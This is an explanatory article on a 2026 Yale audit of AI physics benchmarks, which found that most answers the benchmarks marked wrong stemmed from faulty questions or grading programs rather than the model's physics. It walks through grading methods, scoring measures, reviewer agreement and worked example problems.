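# The 2026 Yale audit of AI physics benchmarks: why only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were physics errors

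## The finding and the background needed to read it

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking procedure, which developers and outside testers use to score AI models. In September 2026, a team led from Yale University posted the preprint *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The team had physicists review 250 answers that four benchmarks had marked wrong, all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists traced 143 of the rejections to a faulty question or a faulty reference answer (the answer the benchmark marks against), and another 95 to faulty grading. The remaining 12, or 4.8%, were the model's own mistakes.

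A case is a benchmark error if the question or its reference answer is defective, whatever the model answered. If both are sound, the case is a grader error when the model was right but the grading program marked it wrong, and a model error when the model was wrong. The 12 physics errors are the cases labeled as model errors.

### Dates, authors and funding

The preprint appeared on 11 September 2026. Three days later its corresponding author, John Sous of Yale, published an essay on the work, *Is Physics Dead?* (2026). Press coverage followed in mid-October. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), published on 16 October, opened with the 12-in-250 figure and described the answers as coming from "AI models", though all 250 came from GPT-5.6-Sol. The team also scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on all six benchmarks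 in the study, but none of their answers are among the 250.

Ali Ansari, Haoran Sun, Andy Zeyi Liu and Mark Jabbour carried out the study, and Lucas Baker, Arman Cohan and Sous designed it. Twelve Yale faculty members advised on the physics of their own fields and endorsed graduate students as reviewers. The paper lists 39 reviewers, all but two of them at Yale. All 39 are also authors.

Jabbour and Baker work at Jump Trading Group, a quantitative trading firm. A gift from Jump and money from the AI initiatives of Yale's provost helped pay for the research, and the paper includes the usual statement that its conclusions are not Jump's. Ansari and colleagues point out that low physics scores would suggest weaknesses in other quantitative work, including finance, so a trading firm has a practical reason to care about the audit's result.

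Sous and Cohan had also built a physics benchmark, described in *Physics* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,297 university-level problems, and the best model of the time scored 59.9%. It is not among the six benchmarks the Yale team audited.

### How a benchmark produces a score

All six benchmarks are closed-ended, meaning each question should have one definite, checkable final answer. A program called the grader compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and accepts or rejects it. The score is the share of answers the grader accepts. The derivation doesn't count, and the grader should accept any mathematically equivalent form of the right answer.

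One question from PHYBench, a benchmark built at Peking University (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), shows the steps. Three small balls of mass $m$ hang in a line from the ceiling on three strings of length $l$. A hammer hits the top ball sideways and gives it a speed $v_0$. The task is to find the tension in the middle string at that instant. The top ball starts to move in a circle around the point where its string meets the ceiling, so it accelerates upward at $v_0^2/l$. The middle ball, seen from the top one, also starts to move in a circle, which adds another $v_0^2/l$. The bottom ball has the same acceleration as the middle ball, and the middle string supports both, so the reference answer is $T = 2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$. A model that answers $2mg + 2mv_0^2/l$ has made a real mistake.

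A person sees that at a glance, but a program needs a procedure, and the benchmarks use different ones. PHYBench's grader follows fixed rules. It uses SymPy, a software library for algebra, to put both expressions into a standard form, and then turns each into a tree whose nodes are the symbols, numbers and operations. The score depends on $r$, the smallest number of node changes that would turn the reference tree into the model's tree, divided by the size of the reference tree. An answer gets 100 points if $r = 0$, $60 - 100r$ points if $r$ is between 0 and 0.6, and 0 points if $r$ is larger. The wrong answer about the balls gets 47 points, so its $r$ is about 0.13. Qiu and colleagues also report a stricter accuracy figure that counts only answers with the full 100 points, and the Yale team used that figure.

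In the other common procedure, a second language model acts as judge and decides whether the response agrees with the reference answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many academic subjects, uses this procedure. PRISM-Physics relies on rules, while UGPhysics applies rules first and offers a language model as an optional back-up. According to the research group Epoch AI, CritPt restricts answers to arrays of numbers, symbolic expressions or Python functions, which an automated system checks. CMT-Benchmark has no public grader, so the Yale team adapted the one from Humanity's Last Exam.

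Whatever the grading procedure, it usually marks each answer only as "correct" or "incorrect". The score therefore drops in the same way whether the question is garbled, the reference answer is wrong, the grader misreads notation, or the model cannot do the physics.

Scores also depend on how one counts repeated attempts, because a model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. The preprint uses two measures:

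- mean@4 is the share of correct answers averaged over four attempts at each question.
- pass@4 is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of four attempts.

Take a question that a model gets right in two attempts out of four. It adds one half to the mean@4 tally and a full point to the pass@4 tally. If the benchmark had only one other question, and the model failed it every time, the mean@4 would be 25% and the pass@4 would be 50%. In general, with $c_i$ correct attempts at question $i$ and $N$ questions,

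$$\text{mean@4} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{4}, \qquad \text{pass@4} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } c_i \geq 1}{N}.$$

Pass@4 can never be lower than mean@4. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, with the original marking, GPT-5.6-Sol had a mean@4 of 47.3% and a pass@4 of 55.9%.

Mixing the two up makes a change look bigger than it was. The News International wrote that one model went from around 32% on CritPt to 94.4%. The lower figure is a mean@5, the same average taken over five attempts, and the higher one is a pass@4. The corrected mean@4 was 87.5%. (The article does warn that the revised scores rest on a smaller set of questions, so that a direct comparison fails for that reason too.)

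### The six benchmarks

The six range from school exercises to problems that resemble the start of a research project.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Level | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | Existing exercises and examinations | Undergraduate | 5,520 (English, text-only part) |
| PHYBench | Exercises adapted by physics students | High school to Physics Olympiad | 500 |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises and examinations | Advanced, graded easy to hard | 1,401 |
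| HLE-Physics | Original questions by subject experts | Graduate | 230 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Original questions by a panel of researchers | Expert researcher | 50 |
| CritPt | Unpublished questions by physicists | Entry-level research | 70 |

HLE-Physics is the Yale team's name for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. CMT stands for condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and other systems of many interacting particles. For *CMT-Benchmark*, Pan, Roggeveen and colleagues (2025) asked specialists from around the world to write and verify its 50 problems. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) present CritPt in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. The technology site The Decoder reports that more than 50 physicists worked on CritPt and that its problems are at the level of doctoral research. Epoch AI counts 71 CritPt challenges, but the preprint uses 70, as do the public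 scores.

The two benchmarks with the best-documented checking, CritPt and PHYBench, were compiled carefully. According to Epoch AI, each CritPt challenge went through more than 40 hours of expert review on average. For PHYBench, Qiu and colleagues had 178 physics students contribute and refine the questions, and reviewers sent back drafts that fell short. Then 81 students, 50 of whom had reached gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, tried the problems and commented on anything unclear. The team kept 500 of the 757 questions that had passed review. One of its stated aims was to remove flawed items, which it saw as a common failing of earlier benchmarks.

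Ansari and colleagues divide the six benchmarks into two groups by the source of their questions. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on public material, while experts wrote the questions in HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt from scratch. The source matters because a model may have been trained on a question and its answer, a problem known as contamination. Language models learn from text across the internet, and Kagan-Kans (2026) explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a model may have memorised the answer to a problem discussed online. A correct answer is then poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru whom Kagan-Kans interviewed, avoided this by testing a model on a problem he had solved but never published.

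PHYBench does not fit neatly into the public group. Qiu and colleagues call all 500 questions original and say that none is easy to find by searching, though they adapted them from exercises for human students, some of them publicly available. Both descriptions can be true, since rewording an exercise can leave its solution unchanged. Contamination could also have come from PHYBench's own release. The Yale team could use only the 100 questions whose answers had been published, and a model trained after that release could have had them in its training data.

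Contamination raises scores, whereas faulty questions and faulty graders mostly lower them. Contamination therefore cannot explain why the reported scores were low, but it does make a high score weaker evidence of skill, so Ansari and colleagues put more weight on the expert-written group. However, most of the 250 rejected answers (152) come from the three benchmarks built on public material, and the other 98 come from HLE-Physics. None come from CMT-Benchmark or CritPt, because the team audited those by a different procedure.

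### The puzzle that prompted the study

Published scores suggested that physics was one of the subjects AI models had not yet mastered. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs public leaderboards for AI models, reported mean@5 scores on CritPt of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 28.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 17.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Sous, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did no better on CritPt than GPT-5.6-Sol. When the Yale team ran HLE-Physics with the original questions and marking, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%. Taken at face value, these scores meant that a leading model failed about half of the graduate-level questions in HLE-Physics and two-thirds of the research-level questions in CritPt.

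This belief was reasonable. Models had by then helped to settle open problems in mathematics, but physics also requires deciding what to leave out of a problem and which assumptions to make, and a model might be excellent at calculation but bad at those decisions. Sous gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, which involves a vast number of strongly interacting electrons. No computer could have handled the direct calculation. Laughlin instead guessed a wavefunction with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour, and the guess was correct.

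But physicists who used the models described them differently. Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics, supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy theory without touching any files himself. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Vibe physics* that the project produced a publishable paper in two weeks, when such work usually takes a year. In the abstract of *10,000 Einsteins*, a talk to the American Physical Society, he compared current models to "excellent and capable graduate student researchers". Ansari and colleagues cite Schwartz's project and a 2026 paper on the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, as part of the reason for their study.

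Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi of La Sapienza University in Rome asked Claude for help when they got stuck on the jamming problem, which concerns systems that suddenly turn rigid while staying disordered. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude's proof had many errors, but its basic approach looked promising, and the two physicists followed it to a surprisingly simple solution. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) that AI also makes it practical to use data from old experiments to answer new questions, even when the original computing systems and code no longer exist.

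None of this contradicts the low scores outright. Parisi and Zamponi had to repair what Claude gave them. Schwartz's paper went through more than 110 drafts, and according to the summary on Anthropic's website, Claude was sloppy enough that only someone with expertise in the field could judge its accuracy. A model that gets half its answers wrong could still be very useful to a physicist who can tell which ones to discard. Ansari and colleagues say that such projects do not rigorously measure what models can do, because each involved a human expert or an outside check for hours or weeks. The anecdotes gave them a reason to doubt the scores, but testing that doubt required physicists to read the rejected answers.

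## How the 250 rejected answers were chosen and reviewed

In Ansari and colleagues' original scoring, the graders rejected more than 3,300 answers by the three models on the four benchmarks that the 250 came from. That was far more than volunteers with their own research could read closely, so the team made a separate set of attempts, the audit run, with a single model and rules that limited the number of cases.

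GPT-5.6-Sol answered the questions at its High setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much work it does before answering. For each question, the team stored one response and the grader's verdict on it. The team sent a reviewer only the questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt.

### The audit run

The team used 502 questions, all text-only. It kept 202 questions from HLE-Physics after removing 28 that involve other material, such as images. It took the 100 PHYBench questions with published answers, having asked the benchmark's makers for the other answers and not received them. From the 1,401 questions in PRISM-Physics, the team removed 549 that depend on images and 19 that had formatting or loading problems, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 833. It also drew 100 at random from the English text-only part of UGPhysics.

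The number of attempts was not the same everywhere:

| Benchmark | Questions | Attempts allowed | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | Up to 5, the fifth with tools | 104 | 98 |
| PHYBench | 100 | Up to 5, no tools | 44 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 1, no tools | 26 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 1, no tools | 78 | 22 |
| Total | 502 | | 252 | 250 |

Where the model had five attempts, the team stopped as soon as the grader accepted one. On PHYBench, an answer with partial credit counted as rejected.

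The number of attempts affects which questions reach a reviewer. Suppose GPT-5.6-Sol gets a kind of question right half the time, and the grader always recognises a right answer. With one attempt, half of these questions end up among the rejected. With five attempts, the chance of failing every time is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. If instead the reference answer is wrong, the model can give the right answer five times and the grader will reject it each time. Allowing five attempts therefore removes most of the model's occasional slips from the rejected set but keeps nearly all the faulty questions. This is an efficient way to find faulty questions, but it also means reviewers of HLE-Physics and PHYBench saw few of the mistakes that the model makes only some of the time.

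Reviewers did not see all five attempts either. For PHYBench, the team kept only the highest-scoring attempt, the one whose formula came closest to the reference answer in the grader's tree comparison. So a reviewer could find that the stored answer was correct and the grader was wrong, regardless of what the model wrote in the other four attempts.

No physicist checked the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. The review therefore could not catch any case where the grader accepted a wrong answer, or where a model matched a faulty reference answer by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The 252 questions stayed in the sets that the team later used for its corrected scores.

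The audit run was separate from the scoring run, and the grader accepted a different number of answers in each. On the same 100 PRISM-Physics questions, it accepted 26 answers from a single attempt in the audit run. In the scoring run it accepted an average of 13 per attempt, and only 24 questions had an accepted answer in any of four attempts. The reviewers found no physics errors among the 74 rejections in the audit run, so the difference probably comes from how the model happened to write its answers and how the grader read them. On UGPhysics, the grader accepted fewer answers in the audit run, 78 compared with an average of 83 in the scoring run.

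### The reviewers and the material in front of them

Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 rejected answers. Sous thanks Yale's physics faculty and graduate researchers for carrying out the audits. Faculty members could serve as reviewers in the separate audit of CritPt, and the list of 39 reviewers includes five of the twelve faculty advisers. It also includes two of the four people who carried out the study, Haoran Sun and Andy Zeyi Liu.

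Each student chose an area of expertise and received questions they had not reviewed before. Each contributor was asked to complete 30 reviews in the review software and could skip up to 15 questions outside their field. For each question, the reviewer was given the problem statement, the reference solution, GPT-5.6-Sol's stored response, and a preliminary review written by an AI system.

The preliminary review presumably saved time, since checking a derivation is quicker when the doubtful step is already marked. But it also kept reviewers from coming to the question fresh. If the AI system had wrongly declared a problem ambiguous, a tired student on the twenty-fifth review of the batch might well have agreed. In their statement on the use of AI, Ansari and colleagues write that human experts made or verified all the final labels and that the reviewers took full responsibility for them. They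 do not say there how often a reviewer overruled the preliminary review.

### How a reviewer chose a label

The reviewer gave each case exactly one of the three labels. The reviewer first checked the problem statement and the reference solution, and a defect in either determined the label. If both were sound, the reviewer then judged the model's answer, accepting any convention consistent with the problem statement.

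The order matters when more than one thing has gone wrong. For example, a question about a gas might leave out the temperature, and a response might assume one and then lose a factor of two in the algebra. The reviewer should label this a benchmark error, and the algebra error is not counted.

The benchmark and the grader can also both be at fault. This happens when the reference solution contains a wrong intermediate formula but ends in the right answer, and the grader then rejects the model's matching answer. Under the team's rule, this is also a benchmark error.

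Physics problems always leave some assumptions unstated, so the team also counted a missing assumption as a benchmark error only if the solver needs it to determine the intended answer and cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem statement. A school exercise about a sliding block that never mentions air resistance would normally pass, because solvers know to ignore it. A question would normally be counted as an error if its numerical answer depends on which of two common conventions the solver picks. Many real cases lie between these examples, and a specialist may find an assumption obvious that a student from a neighbouring field would want written down.

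### How often reviewers agreed

The students produced 446 reviews. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions, and one person reviewed the other 54 because the team had too few reviewers to cover every question twice. Among the questions with two reviews, the labels matched in 140 cases (71.4%) and differed in 56 (28.6%). A third review settled each disagreement.

Two people assigning labels at random, in the proportions of the final count, would agree about 47% of the time. The students agreed clearly more often than that, though they still disagreed on a fair number of answers.

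The disagreements fell into three kinds:

| The two labels | HLE-Physics | PHYBench | PRISM-Physics | UGPhysics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error or grader error | 11 | 4 | 17 | 2 | 34 |
| Benchmark error or model error | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Grader error or model error | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 19 | 3 | 56 |

In 34 of the 56 cases, neither reviewer blamed the model. Half of these come from PRISM-Physics, where the model's answer was often correct and reviewers had to decide whether the question was also flawed. A reviewer who noticed a gap in the problem statement would choose benchmark error, and one who thought the gap harmless would choose grader error.

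The 19 disagreements between benchmark error and model error are harder to settle. In each, one reviewer thought the model had made a mistake on a fair question, and the other thought the question was unfair. Thirteen of these cases are in HLE-Physics, whose graduate-level questions often depend on specialised knowledge of what a problem assumes. In only three other cases, the reviewers disagreed about whether the model had answered a sound question correctly. In total, exactly one of the two reviewers saw a physics error by the model on 22 questions, so the final figure of 12 depends partly on the third reviews.

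### The final labels

After the third reviews, the count stood as follows:

| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The types of error differed across the four benchmarks. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules, accounted for 88 of the 95 grader errors. HLE-Physics, which uses a language model as judge, had only four grader errors but accounted for 86 of the 143 benchmark errors and 8 of the 12 model errors. Model errors made up 8.2% of rejections on HLE-Physics, 5.4% on PHYBench, 4.5% on UGPhysics and zero on PRISM-Physics.

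The overall 4.8% is an average of these shares, weighted by how many rejected answers each benchmark supplied. The team took every text-only question from HLE-Physics but only 100 of the 833 usable ones from PRISM-Physics. If it had taken 200 from PRISM-Physics and found the same pattern, it would have had 74 more rejections but no additional model errors, and the overall figure would have dropped to 3.7%.

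### The separate procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt

The team could not pick out rejected answers in the same way for the two remaining benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. CritPt's evaluation service returns only a total score, and the grading program for CMT-Benchmark was not available. Reviewers therefore examined all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 of the 70 CritPt questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly.

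Specialists chose problems that matched their expertise, and only one person reviewed each problem. The reviewer was supposed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They then checked the problem statement, the reference solution and the final answer, including any numerical calculation. Because the official answers to CritPt are not public, reviewers had to solve those problems themselves and compare the model's responses with their own results. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results independently. Each reviewer then sent an evaluation form and any revised files to the project team, which checked them.

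Reviewers also repaired faulty CMT-Benchmark questions where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition or stating which convention applies. On the other four benchmarks, the team dropped every question with a benchmark error. Repair makes more sense for a small set of hard problems like CMT-Benchmark, which would otherwise have lost more than half of its questions.

This procedure is more thorough in some respects, because it covers questions that the model got right and because a reviewer who has sketched a solution first is less likely to miss a mistake in the reference solution. Its weakness is that only one person judges each question. When two students reviewed the same question on the other benchmarks, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time, and there is no comparable figure for the specialists.

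In CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers found benchmark errors in 30 of the 50 questions. They repaired 29 of these and excluded one. They found two model errors among the other 20 questions. In CritPt, they found benchmark errors in 21 of the 56 questions, of which they repaired 19 and excluded two. They found five model errors among the other 35. The reviewers could not count grader errors for either benchmark because they did not have the original graders' verdicts on individual answers.

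### From 12 of 250 to 19 of 308

If one adds these cases to the 250, the total number of labeled errors is 308, of which 19 are model errors:

| Source | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks with rejected answers | 143 | 95 | 12 | 250 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 32 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 26 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | 308 |

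Adding the 58 cases from the two benchmarks raises the model's share from 4.8% to 6.2%, but the two percentages measure different things. The original 250 are all answers that a grader had marked wrong. The additional 58 include 51 faulty questions, which count even if the model's answer matched the reference. They leave out grader errors and the 48 questions on which the specialists found nothing wrong with either the benchmark or the model. Ansari and colleagues seem right to keep the two benchmarks out of their main count.

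For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the model's error rate is more informative when calculated only over the sound questions. GPT-5.6-Sol made errors on 7 of those 55 questions, or 13%.

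## Correct answers that the grader rejected

In the 95 rejections labeled as grader errors, the physics is right on both sides and the mistake lies in the comparison.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. If the true tension in a string is $2mg$ and the model answers $2mg$, but the reference answer is $3mg$, the grader correctly reports a mismatch. A better grader would do the same, so this is a benchmark error. Rejecting $mg + mg$ when the reference answer is $2mg$ is a grader error.

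Setting each benchmark's grader errors beside the answers that its grader accepted gives a rough idea of how many right answers the grader recognised:

| Benchmark | Grading procedure | Accepted | Grader errors | Right answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 44 | 40 | 52% |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 26 | 48 | 35% |
| UGPhysics | Rules, then a language model | 78 | 3 | 96% |
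| HLE-Physics | Language model | 104 | 4 | 96% |

The last column is the number of accepted answers divided by the sum of accepted answers and grader errors. This assumes that every accepted answer was right, which nobody checked. The PHYBench figure is probably too high, because the model had up to five chances to write an answer that the grader could read. The UGPhysics figure probably also overstates how well the original grader performed, because the Yale team replaced that grader's back-up judge, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a stronger model. The gap between the two kinds of grading is still large.

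### How PHYBench's grader works

PHYBench grades answers with a method called Expression Edit Distance. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the grader first looks for the final answer ina box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas. It strips out the formatting and converts the formula into a SymPy expression. It then simplifies the model's formula and the reference formula, treating every symbol as positive to save time, and tests whether they are equal by algebra and by substituting numbers. If they are equal, the answer gets 100 points.

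The grader compares the two trees only if the two answers are not equal, and then awards partial credit of $60 - 100r$ points. To calculate $r$, it counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of nodes.

In the problem of the three hanging balls, the reference answer, $2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$, simplifies to $2m(gl + 2v_0^2)/l$. Its tree has 15 nodes. Six are the symbols and numbers in $2$, $m$, $g$, $l$ and the two parts of $v_0^2$, one is the coefficient 2 in front of $v_0^2$, two are the $l$ and the $-1$ in $l^{-1}$ (SymPy's way of storing a division), and six are the operations that join them. The wrong answer, $2mg + 2mv_0^2/l$, simplifies to $2m(gl + v_0^2)/l$, which lacks the coefficient 2 and the multiplication that attaches it. Two deletions turn the reference tree into the wrong one, so $r$ is 2/15 and the score is 47. Another wrong answer, $mv_0^2/(2l)$, which leaves out gravity, is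 seven edits away and scores 13.

The method also reduces the penalty for larger omissions. Inserting or deleting a whole branch of $x$ nodes counts as $0.6(x-5)+5$ edits if $x$ is more than five, so a missing branch of ten nodes counts as eight edits instead of ten. A model that omits one physical term but gets the others right therefore loses fewer marks.

In the Yale audit, the grader gives no partial credit. A formula scores only if it reaches the equality test in readable form and passes it. An error in formatting, conversion or computation results in a score of zero.

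### The rope around three balls

One PHYBench problem has three identical balls, each of weight $P$, touching one another on a smooth surface. A rope ties them together at the height of their centres, and a fourth identical ball sits on top. The task is to find the tension $T$ in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. A line from the top centre to a lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is $\sqrt{2/3}$ and whose sine is $1/\sqrt{3}$. Three contact forces $N$ hold up the top ball, so $3N\sqrt{2/3} = P$ and $N = P/\sqrt{6}$. Each lower ball feels an outward push of $N/\sqrt{3} = P/(3\sqrt{2})$. The two straight stretches of rope that leave the ball are at 60° to each other and together pull it inward with a force of $\sqrt{3}\,T$. Setting the push equal to the pull gives

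$$T = \frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{18}.$$

GPT-5.6-Sol gave the first form, and the reference answer is the second. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of one by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the other, and both are about $0.136P$. The grader gave the model's answer zero points, but the reviewer wrote, "Expressions are algebraically the same."

Ansari and colleagues do not report why the grader rejected this answer. The equality test itself probably didn't fail, because SymPy automatically rewrites $1/\sqrt{6}$ as $\sqrt{6}/6$. The two formulas should therefore have been identical before any comparison, and a numerical check would have confirmed that they were equal. It is more likely that an earlier step failed and the grader returned its default zero. The answer may not have been in the expected box, or the converter may have failed to parse the formula as the model typed it.

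A later physics benchmark, *CMPhysBench*, offers some support for this explanation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adopted Expression Edit Distance for its 520 problems in condensed matter physics and found that it handled untidy LaTeX poorly. They added many cleaning steps, such as balancing brackets, unifying different characters for the minus sign, and removing phrases like "Final Answer:".

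Qiu and colleagues blame the zero for the rope problem on the model's incorrect format. A student who ignored exam instructions could lose marks too, but PHYBench's score is supposed to measure reasoning about physics. The same team criticises MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, because models lost marks over details such as whether they included units, and says plainly that these were not failures of reasoning. By that standard, the model's formatting error on the rope problem was not a failure of reasoning either.

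### The diver

PRISM-Physics also grades by fixed rules, but its questions can call for several results at once. In one, a diver drops from a 10-metre board. Under water, buoyancy cancels the diver's weight, and the only remaining force is a drag of $bV^2$, where $V$ is the speed. The answers were as follows:

| Result | GPT-5.6-Sol | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact and time of fall | $V_0 = 14$ m/s, $T \approx 1.43$ s | $V_0 = 14$ m/s, $T = 1.43$ s |
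| Equation of motion | $m\,dV/dt = -bV^2$ | $m\,d^2x/dt^2 = -b\,(dx/dt)^2$ |
| Speed at depth $x$ | $V_0 e^{-bx/m}$ | $V_0 e^{-\frac{b}{m}x}$ |
| Depth where the speed is $V_0/10$ | $x \approx 5.76$ m | $x = \frac{5}{2}\ln 10$ m $= 5.76$ m |
| Depth at time $t$ | $\frac{m}{b}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{bV_0}{m}t\Big)$, called $x(t)$ | $\frac{m}{b}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{bV_0 t}{m}\Big)$, called $x$ |

Since $V$ is $dx/dt$, the two equations of motion are the same. The other differences are a rounding sign, the position of a fraction, and $x(t)$ in place of $x$. The grader marked the answer wrong, but the reviewer wrote that the two responses were identical.

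Again, the preprint does not identify which line caused the rejection. There are many candidates, because the question mixes equations, derivatives, rounded numbers and units. Qiu and colleagues tried to avoid such problems in PHYBench by allowing only a single symbolic expression as the answer, with no equations or decimal approximations, but their grader still rejected 40 correct answers.

### The polymer

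The HLE-Physics example is harder. It models a polymer as a chain of $n$ mass points joined by rigid struts of length $\ell$. When the chain is in contact with a heat reservoir, its ends attract each other with a force proportional to the temperature and, when their separation $x$ is small, to $x$. The task is to find the force law for a thermally isolated chain in terms of $x$, $\ell$, $n$ and the kinetic energy at zero extension, $E(0)$.

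For large $n$, the force in contact with the reservoir is $3k_BTx/(n\ell^2)$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The struts leave the chain about $2n$ independent ways to move, each carrying an energy of $\frac{1}{2}k_BT$, so the kinetic energy is $E = nk_BT$ and the force is $3Ex/(n^2\ell^2)$. Pulling the ends of an isolated chain apart does work on it and heats it. The energy therefore grows as $dE/dx = 3Ex/(n^2\ell^2)$, which gives

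$$F(x) = -\frac{3E(0)\,x}{(n\ell)^2}\,e^{3x^2/2(n\ell)^2}.$$

This is GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, with a minus sign because the force points toward the other end. The reference answer is $3E(0)x/(n\ell)^2$, with no exponential or minus sign. The model also gave the form for very small $x$, where the exponential becomes 1 and the two answers have the same size. The reviewer accepted them as equal after taking the limit and considered the sign a convention.

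The polymer case is less clear than the rope and diving cases. The rope and diving answers agree for all values of the symbols, apart from rounding, but the polymer answers agree only when $x$ is small. The problem statement mentions small $x$ for the chain in contact with the reservoir but doesn't repeat the condition for the isolated chain. The exponential changes the force by only 1.5% at a tenth of the chain's full length, but by 45% at half.

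The physics supports the reviewer's reading. The calculation starts from a linear force law, which is an approximation. With $y = x/(n\ell)$, the next correction to that law changes $3y$ to $3y + \frac{9}{5}y^3$, while the exponential adds $\frac{9}{2}y^3$. These corrections are of the same order, so keeping only one does not give a reliable result beyond small $x$. Someone could argue that the question should have stated the limit and the sign convention, which would make this a benchmark error. That would remove one case from the 95 but leave the 12 model errors unchanged. Only a very strict marker, who ignored the model's own small-$x$ formula, would add it to the 12.

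### How reliable rule-based graders are

A grader's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. The last column of the first table is an estimate of recall.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used rule-based graders. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and collected two model responses to each problem. GPT-4o labeled whether each of the 8,000 responses matched the reference answer. Human annotators checked 1,000 labeled responses, 200 of them from a general science collection, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

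On a strong open model's responses, all three graders had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, falling to 78% on the hardest collection. On the general science questions, where answers vary more in form, one grader accepted only 47% of right answers. The team gives simple examples of equivalent answers that rules can miss, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes, or $0.5\pi$ and 90°.

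Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. This makes the low recall on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics less surprising, since GPT-5.6-Sol is far stronger than any model in their tests. Given the high precision, an answer that those two graders accepted very probably matches the reference answer, although the reference answer could still be wrong.

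In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), Yosef, Anschel and colleagues found similar failures in two other popular sets of grading tools, Lighteval and SimpleRL. They recommend having a language model judge the answers instead.

Another option is to improve the grader's rules. Wang and colleagues' revised version of Expression Edit Distance converts units, allows for rounding, compares the parts of an answer one by one, and moves all terms of an equation to one side before comparing. Its verdicts correlated at 0.90 with those of human experts, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o as a judge. The team that built the revised method made this comparison, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result suggests that much of the trouble with rule-based grading comes from crude rules and could be fixed.

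### Language-model judges and the opposite risk

A language-model judge can recognise a change of notation that no rule covers. Many graders run the rules first and use the model to recheck only the answers the rules reject, which keeps the cost down.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, tested rules alone and rules combined with a model judge on about 2,000 physics answers with human labels. (Their dataset is separate from the Yale benchmark with the same name.) Rules alone graded 38.6% of answers correctly, even with unit conversion built in. Adding GPT-4o raised this to 58.6%, and adding a small judge trained on physics answers instead raised it to 95.9%. The team deliberately filled the test with equivalent forms of the same answers, so the rules would do better on ordinary answers. The small judge was also trained on data made in the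 same way as the test. Still, the gap between it and GPT-4o shows that the choice of judge matters a lot.

Physics seems to be unusually difficult to grade. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,500 answers, 500 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. They selected these from a larger set, favouring answers that five language models judged differently, then keeping only those on which human experts agreed. Every judge they tested did worst on physics. GPT-5 judged 74.6% of the physics answers correctly, compared with 82.6% in mathematics and 89.0% in biology, and the team's own best judge reached 79.6% in physics. Because the test was designed to contain hard cases, GPT-5 would not necessarily misjudge a quarter of all physics answers.

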